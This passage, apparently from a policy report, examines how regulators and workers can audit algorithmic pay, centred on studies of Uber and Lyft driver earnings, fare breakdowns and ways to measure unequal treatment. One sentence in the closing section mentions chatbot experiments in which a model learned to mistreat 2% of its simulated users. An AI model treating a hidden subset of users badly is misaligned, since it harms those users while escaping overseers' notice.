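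- **The code without the random seeds.** The search for explanations was partly random, so honest results varied too. In 25 of 100 comparisons, a search that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than one that was free to use them.
- **Only the explanations.** Detection was practically impossible.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that reproducible results and fixed procedures are better safeguards than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. If a regulator chose the search method, the criterion and the random seed before the company saw any results, the company would have little left to decide. This would also work for personalised decisions, since it doesn't require two similar people. But the company would have to keep a copy of every version of its model, or nobody could reproduce an explanation after the next update.

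### What to ask for in a summary

Even if a company honestly discloses a model with hundreds of features, an overseer can't be expected to understand it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what the overseer should do if it can absorb only a simple description. In their model, a company chooses a scoring function, and the overseer sees how the scores depend on a few features. The overseer can require different weights for those features, and the company complies but still chooses the rest of the function as it likes.

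One of their examples is a firm that lets a manager score job applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their CV has gaps. Suppose that half of the applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The manager adds 20 points for a degree and takes off 20 for a gap. The firm agrees about degrees but thinks the manager should take off only 5 points for a gap, because women have more gaps than men.

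Suppose the firm can take in a summary of only one feature, along with the average score. Degrees account for more of the variation in scores than gaps do (100 against 84, in squared points), so a summary written to describe as much of the scoring as possible will cover degrees. The firm learns that a degree adds 20 points, which is what it wanted, and the penalty for gaps stays at 20. A summary of gaps describes less of the scoring but lets the firm correct the penalty.

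| What the firm does | Average squared distance from the scores it wants |
|---|---|
| Allows both features and sees a summary of degrees | 47.25 |
| Allows only degrees | 5.25 |
| Allows both features and sees a summary of gaps | 0 |

In the second row, the firm bans the use of gaps and so understands the whole rule. This is much better than allowing gaps and asking about degrees, but slightly worse than allowing gaps and asking about gaps, because the firm wants them to have some weight.

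Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of both points. When the overseer and the company want different scores for the same people, the best summary captures as much of that difference as possible. If the overseer is concerned about a gap between two groups, the summary should cover the features that best reveal who belongs to which group, even if other features affect the scores more.

A simple, fully transparent rule is still better when the overseer's own ideal rule is easier to summarise than the difference between what the two sides want. This can happen because the two sides disagree strongly about hundreds of features, or because a simple rule already does nearly everything the overseer wants. The New York pay formula may be an example, since miles and minutes cover much of what the commission wants drivers to be paid for, while a platform could use a driver's history in more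 ways than any short summary could describe.

The researchers tested the theory on credit records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. An unregulated lender with a complex model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants from the white majority than those from minorities. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator used a summary of the model's average behaviour, and almost to zero when it used a summary aimed at group differences. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

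These results assume that the summary is accurate, so they don't solve the bouncer problem. The overseer also needs a specific suspicion to test. A regulator of driver pay might learn that distance and time explain most of the variation in offers, which could be true even if the platform paid less to drivers who seldom refuse. The regulator would do better to ask how much the offer for the same trip changes with a driver's record of refusals.

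### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The overseer in this theory draws the right conclusion from whatever it sees, but real people often don't. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidelines on the subject. Several call for explanations so that the people in charge can understand the algorithm. But the studies Green surveyed suggest that explanations don't improve oversight, and sometimes lead people to trust an algorithm more when it is wrong.

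One of those studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), shows that an explanation can help with one of an overseer's jobs and hinder another. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's estimates.

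The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

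More recent experiments have found similar problems. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people judged whether eight law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

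One group of participants saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed what the model used. People with the fullest display agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule. The researchers chose the extra information because it was irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show that a relevant explanation would have failed.

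People may find bias more easily when they can see results for whole groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard that compared how a job recommender treated different groups. Most participants correctly identified the group the recommender disadvantaged most, although their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43%. The study had no comparison group that saw explanations of single decisions.

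Two studies of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, found that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they oversee the agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked agents' work by running tests and inspecting the output, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

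### When an explanation does help

Explanations seem to work better when people can compare them with something else they know. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the meta-analysis in which explanations had brought no significant improvement. In most of the 74 studies that supplied its 370 results, participants were never told whether their answers were right.

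The reanalysis compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results involved both, and none of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

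The finding makes sense because people who learn the right answers can work out when to believe an explanation. Overseers of personalised pay would find this difficult, because nobody can say afterwards what the correct offer to a driver would have been, and what they learn about one version of the system may not apply to the next.

Showing people the alternatives can also help. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and say which German law each post broke. One group got a single AI suggestion with a short reason. Another got arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, the second group chose the right law more often. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons people gave in their reports and sometimes made them worse.

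Some explanations of single decisions do help people detect bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small study in which people checked a hate speech detector using explanations based on the words in each post. Several types of explanation helped them identify biased predictions, including one that measures how the prediction changes when a word is left out. Readers of these explanations can see the whole post and judge whether a word should have affected the prediction.

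Explaining a single decision helps most when the decision rests on a factual mistake about the person. Suppose the platform tells a driver that her offers are low because she cancelled 12 trips last month. If she cancelled none, she can prove it from her own records without knowing the rule that sets her offers. She is often the only person who would notice the mistake, and she wouldn't know to look for it without the explanation.

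Giving a reason also exposes a dishonest company to some risk. If a bouncer gives no reason for turning someone away, it is hard to show he is inconsistent, but if he blames the person's white shoes, anyone who saw him admit someone else in white shoes has evidence against him. Even Alice's cherry-picked explanation helped her, since she got a raise, reapplied two years later and received the loan.

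Green points out that rights to challenge a decision leave the work to people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know about these rights or can't afford to use them, and a remedy can take a long time. People can also challenge only the mistakes they can recognise. The driver can dispute 12 cancellations that never happened, but she has no record she could use to dispute the platform's estimate that she would work for $10.

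## What studies of ride-hailing pay found

Researchers, drivers' groups and journalists have tried to find out, from outside the companies, whether ride-hailing platforms pay each driver the least they will accept. They have interviewed drivers, pooled drivers' records and compared offers on several phones side by side. Most of their evidence covers the period after Uber and Lyft stopped paying set rates per mile and minute.

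### What drivers noticed

Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) gave the subject its name. Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, uses the term when people earn different hourly wages for broadly similar work under formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, demand and individual behaviour. She also includes decisions about who gets which job, because a driver without passengers earns nothing.

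Dubal's term covers more than personalised pay. If Uber pays more for trips from a busy airport, a driver who waits there will earn more than one who waits in a suburb, even if every driver at the airport gets the same offers. Dubal also cites a study of over a million Uber drivers in which men earned more per hour than women. The study attributes the gap to men's faster driving, longer experience and choice of where to work. A pay formula that didn't depend on who was driving could produce that gap, though it might still be unfair.

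Dubal spent more than eight years studying Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising for better conditions, mostly around San Francisco. She went to their meetings and protests, joined their group texts and interviewed them. Drivers told her that three parts of their pay varied from person to person or in ways they couldn't follow. The first was the base fare, which in California depended on time and distance until Upfront Fares were introduced in 2022. The second was the surge, an extra payment in busy areas, which one driver said might be 10 for him and 8 for someone else at the same moment. The third was the "quest", a bonus of perhaps $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Uber offered quests only to some drivers, and the bonus varied among them.

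A driver Dubal calls Domingo had done 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. He then waited 45 minutes for the last ride, at ten at night in a popular area, and suspected that the app was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses. This worry came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. That shows the suspicion was common, but not that Uber slowed the rides down, because a driver one ride short of a bonus will remember a long wait that he would otherwise forget. A test would need to compare waiting times for drivers at many distances from their bonuses.

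The interviews are better evidence of how people behave when they have to guess the rule. Many drivers had concluded that some surges were fake and stopped responding to them, and members of one text group warned each other to avoid areas the app marked as busy. If the surges were real, these drivers were losing money. An algorithm that learned from their behaviour would have recorded that higher pay didn't attract them.

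Drivers weren't always good judges of their own pay either. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group in California, took part in a study of 55 drivers' records that put average earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. One of the group's leaders told Dubal that when it presented the figure to 65 drivers, none believed it until they had gone through the numbers together.

Dubal argues that platforms could pay less to people who would accept less, and that this possibility is reason enough to act. She doesn't claim to have proved that they do, and Uber denies it. In a 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, the company called the suggestion that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". In Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023), an Uber spokesperson said the company does not consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings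 or earlier trips when it calculates fares. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased and its data cherry-picked.

Uber denies personalising fares, but a driver's income also depends on which trips the app offers her and which bonuses she gets. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", partly on the basis of drivers' behaviour. Suppose a trip pays $30 whoever takes it, but the app shows such trips mainly to drivers who often refuse low-paying ones. Uber would then be personalising earnings, even though it could truthfully say that it doesn't personalise fares.

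### Reassembling the fares

People in Britain and the European Union have the right to obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns and colleagues used this right to get beyond drivers' impressions. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on drivers' behalf, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers also held a session where they showed draft graphs to fifteen drivers, who helped choose what to measure. Most valued a graph that showed hourly pay with and without the time spent waiting for work.

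Uber's app didn't show drivers what passengers had paid, and the company had banned drivers from asking. The data it sent in reply to the requests did include fares, but each driver received 40 to 45 files, and nothing in them linked a fare in one file to a payment in another. The researchers therefore matched fares to payments by time. If one file recorded a trip with a £20 fare and another recorded a £13 payment to the driver at the matching time, they inferred that Uber had kept £7. Its *take rate*, the share of the customer's fare that the platform keeps, was then 35%.

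Fares in the older files could be checked against Uber's commission, which the files listed for each trip until February 2022. The commission always matched the advertised rate, which was 20% at first and later 25%. From that month, the files no longer included the commission, and the fare field no longer showed what the passenger had paid. Passenger fares reappeared in February 2023, around the time Uber changed its pricing, and drivers and customers confirmed that they were correct. The study therefore has take rates from before February 2022 and after February 2023, but not for the year between.

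Other projects, such as FairFare for American drivers, have collected pay data directly from workers. The Shipt Calculator, which researchers built with workers' groups, let people who deliver for the shopping service Shipt pool and compare their pay. According to Binns and colleagues, it showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers differently. Tools like these can start without the platform's help. Access requests can produce records that workers otherwise never see, such as the fares, but the company designs the files and can change them. The requests also take a lot of work. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or hire lawyers before platforms would respond.

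### An average that stayed the same

Before Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain, its fares there depended on time and distance. Drivers received a fixed share, so they earned more when passengers paid more. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023, and by that summer it covered the whole country. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so the share it keeps can differ on every trip.

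On average, drivers still received 75% of the fare. This fits Uber's statement to the press that its take rate had "remained stable for many years". But the median share fell to 71%, and only 46% of drivers still averaged 75% or more. On many trips the driver got between 50% and 60%, and on some less than half. On other trips the driver got more than the passenger had paid, so Uber lost money.

A platform's average share per trip can stay the same while it keeps more money, if it takes a larger share of expensive trips and a smaller share of cheap ones.

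| | Fare | Driver's pay at a fixed 75% | Driver's pay after the change | Driver's share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | £7.50 | £9 | 90% |
| Long trip | £30 | £22.50 | £18 | 60% |
| Both trips | £40 | £30 | £27 | 67.5% |

The average of 90% and 60% is still 75%, but the driver has lost £3 and Uber's revenue has risen by 30%, from £10 to £13. If a company reported only the average of these percentages, the figure would be accurate but would completely hide the change. Adding up the money before calculating the percentage would reveal it.

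The British records follow this pattern. As fares rose, Uber's share rose too, and drivers earned less per minute, both in pounds and as a share of the fare. For each hour of driving, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Binns and colleagues call this Uber's surplus. It isn't profit, because Uber's other costs, which the researchers assumed had stayed about the same, still have to come out of it. They don't say they adjusted the figures for inflation, which was high in Britain between the two periods, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

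Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers its average take rate for each week. Uber calculates this rate after subtracting passengers' discounts and third-party fees, so it is lower than the researchers' figure. Because it is a weekly average, drivers also can't see which trips Uber takes the most from.

### Lower pay, mostly from waiting

Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged on and ready for work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay fell by both measures.

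| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of their time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from about 60% to about 53%. On these figures, roughly four-fifths of the fall in pay came from extra waiting and a fifth from lower pay for the work itself. Even a complete explanation of how Uber prices a trip would therefore leave out most of the reason these drivers earned less. They would also need to know how many drivers Uber had recruited and how it shared out the trips.

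The averages for all drivers include people who joined after the change, and who tended to earn more, so Binns and colleagues looked separately at 114 drivers with records for both years. These drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 worse off and 21 better off. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike those in the table, are not adjusted for inflation.

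The two groups, of 93 and 21 drivers, earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, although the gap had narrowed somewhat by the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, and more of their trips paid close to the old 75% share.

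None of this shows that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Uber took on many new drivers in the same period, and passenger numbers and traffic may also have changed. The volunteers were a small share of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with complaints are more likely to sign up for such a project. Worker Info Exchange also has an interest in the result, since its international organisation is suing Uber over dynamic pay on behalf of drivers in seven countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The changes in take rates are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the rate couldn't vary from trip to trip under the old system.

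The study doesn't establish that Uber personalised pay either. The 21 drivers who gained might have worked in better areas or been luckier with their trips. To find out whether Uber would have paid two drivers differently for the same trip, the researchers would have needed to see what it offered each of them.

### Did pay become unpredictable?

Drivers in the British study complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance, duration and time of day. They then tested each model on trips from other years and scored its predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

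| Model trained on trips from | Score on 2023 trips | Score on 2024 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | | 0.89 |

A model trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting 2023 pay, and Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay very well, with a score of 0.89. A model trained on 2021 trips had scored 0.84 for 2022, when Uber still used the old system. So pay was no more random than before. Uber had replaced one fairly regular rule with another, and someone with enough recent records could learn the new one.

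The claim about lost experience also needs some care. The paper describes all the older data as poor for predicting pay in 2023 and 2024, but models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 did fairly well for both years, and those trained on data from 2019 and 2020 did fairly well for 2024. When the researchers trained models on all the years up to a certain date, those ending anywhere from 2018 to 2022 failed in both 2023 and 2024, while the one ending in 2017 scored nearly 0.7. If these models reflected drivers' experience, drivers who stopped learning in 2017 would understand the new system better than those who kept learning, which seems unlikely.

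The failures are also suspiciously large. A score of −54 means the typical error was more than seven times the normal spread in pay between trips. If trips usually vary by about £8 either side of the average, the model was wrong by about £60 a trip, and no driver relying on memory would be that far out. One of the 60 facts may have changed its meaning in Uber's files around 2022, as the fare field did, and caused these errors. The scores would then be weak evidence of what drivers could predict.

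Still, individual drivers lost the ability to work out the rule from a published rate. To work out the new rule, the researchers needed a computer and the pooled records of many drivers. A driver also has to predict which trips the app will send her, which the models didn't predict. Her knowledge is useful only until Uber changes the system again. Dubal met drivers who had found a way to reach their income targets and were devastated when it stopped working. She doubts that a right to see the algorithm would help them much, because companies change their systems faster than courts decide cases.

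Pay could be personalised even if a model predicts it well. A model with an R² of 0.89 leaves 11% of the variation in pay unexplained, so its typical error is about a third of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is £8, the typical error is about £2.60 a trip. Uber could pay some drivers £1 less than others for every trip, and a model with no information about the drivers would still predict pay very well.

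### Drivers who refuse less

Kala, an economics researcher at the University of California, Irvine, has tested for personalisation more directly in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. Uber switched its American drivers to algorithmic pay at different times, so she uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in pay in places that have switched with changes over the same period in places that haven't. Suppose average pay per trip falls from $13.00 to $12.20 in a city that switches in spring, and rises from $13.00 to $13.10 in a city that switches in autumn. The estimated effect is a loss of 90 cents. Unlike the British study, this method allows for anything that affected both cities equally, such as a rise in petrol prices. It assumes that pay in the two cities would otherwise have moved together.

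Kala finds that the switch significantly reduced earnings per trip and made pay more unequal between drivers. It also shortened drivers' waits between trips and lowered passengers' fares. The fall in earnings was larger for drivers who had refused fewer trips. She considers this consistent with an algorithm that learns drivers' reservation wages from the offers they accept and reject, as the platform does in the ratchet model. Such an algorithm would contradict Uber's statement that it doesn't use acceptance rates or earlier trips.

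The same result could arise without any personalisation. Suppose a platform pays $13 for every trip, then switches to offers of $8, $12 and $16, which it makes equally often to every driver. A driver who accepts every offer now averages $12 a trip, while one who refuses the $8 offers averages $14. The first earns a dollar less per trip than before and the second a dollar more, although both saw the same offers. Researchers need data on the offers drivers turned down, as well as the trips they took, to distinguish the effect of personalised offers from that of drivers' choices.

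A driver's hourly income also depends on how many trips she completes. A driver who makes $12 every 30 minutes earns $24 an hour. If her pay drops to $11 but she completes a trip every 27 minutes, she earns $24.44 an hour. Waits got shorter in Kala's study, so lower pay per trip didn't necessarily mean lower pay per hour.

This difference may also explain why the British and American results on refusals seem to conflict. In Britain, drivers who accepted more trips did slightly better after the change, while in America those who refused fewer trips lost more. The British researchers measured pay per hour, including waiting time. A driver who takes nearly every trip waits less, so she may well earn less on each trip and still earn more over the day. Neither an overseer nor a driver could tell from one of these measures alone whether being selective increases a driver's earnings.

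### Seven phones on one table

Comparing offers rather than completed trips removes this problem. Two brothers who drive for Uber tried this in 2023 by opening their apps in the same room, and one got slightly better offers for nearly identical jobs. More Perfect Union, a labour news outlet, then ran a larger version with seven drivers in West Hollywood, which Gardner describes in *Here’s What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*.

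The drivers put their phones on a table and watched for trips that an app offered to more than one of them. They kept Uber open for about 45 minutes and Lyft for about 15.

| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Trips offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Trips with different pay for different drivers | 29 | 31 |
| Average gap when pay differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

This is the most direct evidence that two people can get different offers for the same trip at about the same time. But the test took place in one room over an hour, and Gardner uses it to support an accusation his outlet was already making against the companies. The RideShare Guy, a website for drivers that helped run the test, had also published the brothers' video. None of this makes the figures wrong, but nobody has repeated the test with a plan announced in advance, more drivers and more cities.

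The gaps on Uber are small enough to have ordinary causes. Phones in the same room may report slightly different positions, and traffic may change in the few seconds between offers. Gardner notes that the gap was 7 cents when two drivers got different offers and 15 cents when more than three did. A wider gap is expected in larger groups even if the app treats them no more unequally, because the distance between the highest and lowest of several numbers tends to grow with how many there are. If offers varied randomly along a bell curve and two drivers' offers typically differed by 7 cents, the highest and lowest of four to seven offers would typically be 13 to 17 cents apart.

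Small amounts can still matter to Uber. One of the test's organisers pointed out that the company was arranging 2.7 billion trips a quarter, so one cent per trip adds up to $27 million a quarter. But the 12 cents is the gap between the best and worst offers, and Uber saves that much only if it tends to pay the lower figure to the driver who takes the trip.

The position of a phone is much less likely to explain Lyft's average gap of $1.54, but the gap doesn't show that Lyft had inferred anything about the drivers. Some drivers might have had bonuses for a certain type of car, as Uber's electric-vehicle drivers do. Lyft might also have been testing different offers at random, as a bandit method does.

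The organisers could help to tell these apart by also recording which driver got the lowest offer each time. Over 31 trips, random trials would spread the lowest offers fairly evenly among the seven drivers. If the same two people kept getting them, the app would evidently be treating those drivers differently. The organisers could then look for what the two had in common and check whether their offers improved after they had refused low ones for a few weeks. Seven people would be too few to settle the cause, but a union with a few hundred members could run such a test without the company's help.

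### Lyft's guarantee and fare breakdown

Platforms can also give drivers this information themselves. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed each driver at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after fees that go to governments and other outside bodies, and promised to make up any shortfall. At the same time, it began showing drivers what the passenger paid for each trip and how much of that went to outside fees, Lyft and the driver. Drivers had previously seen such a breakdown only in their weekly totals.

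Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied the effects with data from 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Lyft introduced the changes in its major markets, including Los Angeles, three months before the rest of the country. Drivers from two neighbouring markets joined the scheme as soon as they dropped off a passenger in Los Angeles, so the researchers compared drivers who were already in the scheme with similar drivers who weren't, using four methods.

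| Comparison | Drivers | Increase in weekly driving hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in or near Los Angeles, against those not yet in the scheme | 55,219 | 33.3% |
| Drivers just inside the Los Angeles boundary, against those just outside | 9,040 | 19.4% |
| Drivers in the scheme, against themselves a year earlier | 5,055 | 21.7% |
| The same, but only drivers who worked entirely in Los Angeles beforehand and joined in the first week | 1,335 | 8.6% |

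All four estimates are positive, but the strictest sample gives the smallest one. The comparison is imperfect because drivers entered the scheme by completing a trip, so every new entrant worked that week, while some of the comparison group did not. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for the previous winter, when Lyft had made no such change, and report that this supported their findings. The increase was largest just after drivers joined and shrank over the following three months.

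"Driving hours" here run from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, because Lyft's data don't show when a driver is logged on and waiting. A driver who spent as long in her car as before but got more trips could therefore count as having worked longer. The paper's figures for hourly earnings, which rose by at least 18%, also need caution, because they count hourly earnings as zero in weeks when people didn't drive. Someone who drove in more weeks would appear to have had a raise even if her pay per hour of driving hadn't changed.

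### Separating the guarantee from the breakdown

Drivers got both changes together, so the study can't measure the effect of either one alone. Li and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at drivers' earlier pay. For 7,232 drivers who had received more than 70% in every week before the change, the guarantee promised no more than they were already getting. Their hours rose by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% among the other 47,987 drivers. The researchers take this to mean that each change had its own effect, and suggest that the breakdown may have mattered more.

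A guarantee can be valuable to people who haven't needed it yet, as insurance is, so the breakdown may not explain everything that happened in the first group. Another comparison in the paper supports this. Drivers whose hourly earnings had been steady increased their hours by about 38%, while those whose earnings had been erratic showed no reliably detectable increase. Both groups got the same breakdown, so if seeing the passenger's fare were enough to make people drive more, the second group should have responded too. Li and colleagues suggest that steady earners chose their work to avoid uncertainty and therefore valued the guarantee more, though they call this way of identifying cautious drivers "a little tenuous".

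Drivers also changed which trips they took. The share of their trips starting in high-demand areas rose by 17%, and the share in peak hours rose by 7%. Cancellations of accepted trips rose by 0.6%, and passengers waited about 2% longer for pickups. Li and colleagues see these changes as strategic responses to the fare breakdown. Drivers who could see how Lyft divided each fare might have learned which kinds of trips were worth taking and dropped some of the others.

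Geography may explain part of the move towards busy areas. Of the 48 zip codes with the highest demand, 42 were in Los Angeles, and drivers from the neighbouring markets could join the scheme only by going there.

The guarantee may also have encouraged drivers to choose trips differently. Suppose a driver's pay for the week is well below 70% of her passengers' payments, so Lyft will have to make up the difference. She can choose between a trip with a $30 fare that pays her $18 and one with a $24 fare that pays her $20. Normally she should take the second. But once Lyft tops up her week, each trip is worth 70% of its fare to her, which is $21 for the first and $16.80 for the second, so she should take the first. She can learn which trips have high fares only from the breakdown, so the guarantee's effect on her choice depends on the breakdown, and grouping drivers by their past pay cannot fully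 separate the effects of the two changes.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers, passengers and Lyft all gained, and that guarantees like this one might replace minimum pay laws. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. The study covers one part of California for three months after the change, when Lyft was competing with Uber for drivers. Some of the extra hours may have come from people who switched from Uber, which would help Lyft without increasing the total work available to drivers. If Uber copied the scheme, that part of the gain would disappear.

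### What a breakdown lets people check

After every trip, Lyft's breakdown gives a driver the figure that the British researchers had to reconstruct by matching files, though it doesn't show why she got $14 of a $25 fare. Drivers who pooled their breakdowns could soon find out whether Lyft took more from expensive trips.

Lyft's guarantee also protects drivers against the misleading average, because Lyft adds up all the money for the week before working out the percentage. On the two British trips, where the driver got £27 of £40, a promise to keep the average share at 75% would have cost Uber nothing, but a guarantee of 70% of the total would have required it to pay her another £1.

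However, how informative a breakdown is depends on its categories. Uber, for example, calculates its take rate after deducting insurance and other costs, which makes the rate look smaller. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who studied the records of three Uber drivers in Florida and Texas who together had completed 50,000 trips over about a decade. The drivers' share of what passengers paid fell from over 80% in the early years to about 60% in 2019, and Sherman finds that by 2026 drivers in many US cities were getting less than half. In the trips that FairFare collected, base pay came to 55% of what customers paid.

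Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made along the same 60-mile route. Uber reported insurance and operating expenses ranging from $13.75 to $50 per trip. The day, time and type of service didn't explain the differences. Reported expenses were higher when the passenger paid more, and also when the driver earned less.

Records from a single driver can't show that the algorithm is pricing workers rather than risk, as Sellers concludes, because they don't include what anyone else would have earned on the same road. But the pattern suggests that the expenses may not be a separate measurement of cost. Suppose a passenger pays $100, the driver gets $50, and Uber declares $20 as its own share and labels the remaining $30 as expenses. If the driver's pay drops to $40 and Uber still declares $20, the expenses have to rise to $40, even though the trip costs no more to insure.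 A driver could check that every such breakdown added up and still not know how much Uber was keeping.

Lyft's guarantee could have a similar weakness, since it applies only to what remains after outside fees. On a $25 fare, the driver's 70% is $14 if those fees are $5, but $11.90 if they are $8. Checking whether Lyft has kept its promise requires comparing the fees it deducts with what it paid to the governments and other bodies that charge them.

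## What to measure across people

A driver's fare breakdown doesn't show how the platform treats anyone else, but an overseer can find out by collecting results from many people, without relying on the company's own account. The hard part is choosing figures that reveal differences in treatment.

### The same average from different platforms

Suppose two ride-hailing platforms have ten drivers each. Every driver completes 100 trips, and every passenger pays $20. Platform A keeps 25% of each fare. Platform B keeps 20% from eight of its drivers and 45% from the other two. Both could truthfully advertise that they keep 25% of fares overall, but two of B's drivers get $11 a trip while the other eight get $16.

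Calculating the percentage from the total money across all trips would reveal a platform that takes a larger share of expensive fares, but it doesn't help here because every fare is the same. B even looks more generous than A on the median trip.

The standard deviation, which measures how far payments typically lie from their average, is zero at A and $2 at B. But it doesn't show whether the same people are always paid less. Platform C also keeps 45% of one fare in five and 20% of the rest, but it picks those trips at random. C's payments would look just like B's unless someone grouped the trips by driver.

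| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay per trip | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Median pay per trip | $15 | $16 | $16 |
| Standard deviation across trips | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Standard deviation across drivers' averages | $0 | $2 | about $0.20 |
| Lowest driver's average | $15 | $11 | about $14.70 |

The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, combines differences between drivers with differences among each driver's own trips. At B, all 4 squared dollars of variance come from differences between drivers. At C, only about 0.04 does, and the rest comes from variation that every driver sees from one trip to the next.

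This calculation requires knowing which trips belong to the same driver, but not who she is, so a random code can replace her name. Pickup times and places could still identify her, which is a reason to publish the totals rather than the individual trips.

Small samples are a bigger problem. If a union has records from three of B's drivers, chosen at random, there is a 47% chance that neither of the two badly paid drivers is among them. In the chatbot experiments, a model learned to mistreat only 2% of its simulated users. At that rate, an overseer would need a random sample of 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one mistreated user. Relying on volunteers with complaints may make the harm easier to find, but it makes the frequency of the harm harder to estimate.

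The figures also don't show why B pays two drivers less. Those two might rent their cars from the platform, with the rent included in the 45%. B would have to tell the overseer this, but the overseer could then check whether every driver who rents a car gets $11 and nobody else does.

### The same basket for different shoppers

Real drivers make different trips, so a gap between their averages may come from the work. A paired test avoids this by giving different people the same task at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a paired test that the advocacy group ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, the outlet that ran the test with seven drivers.

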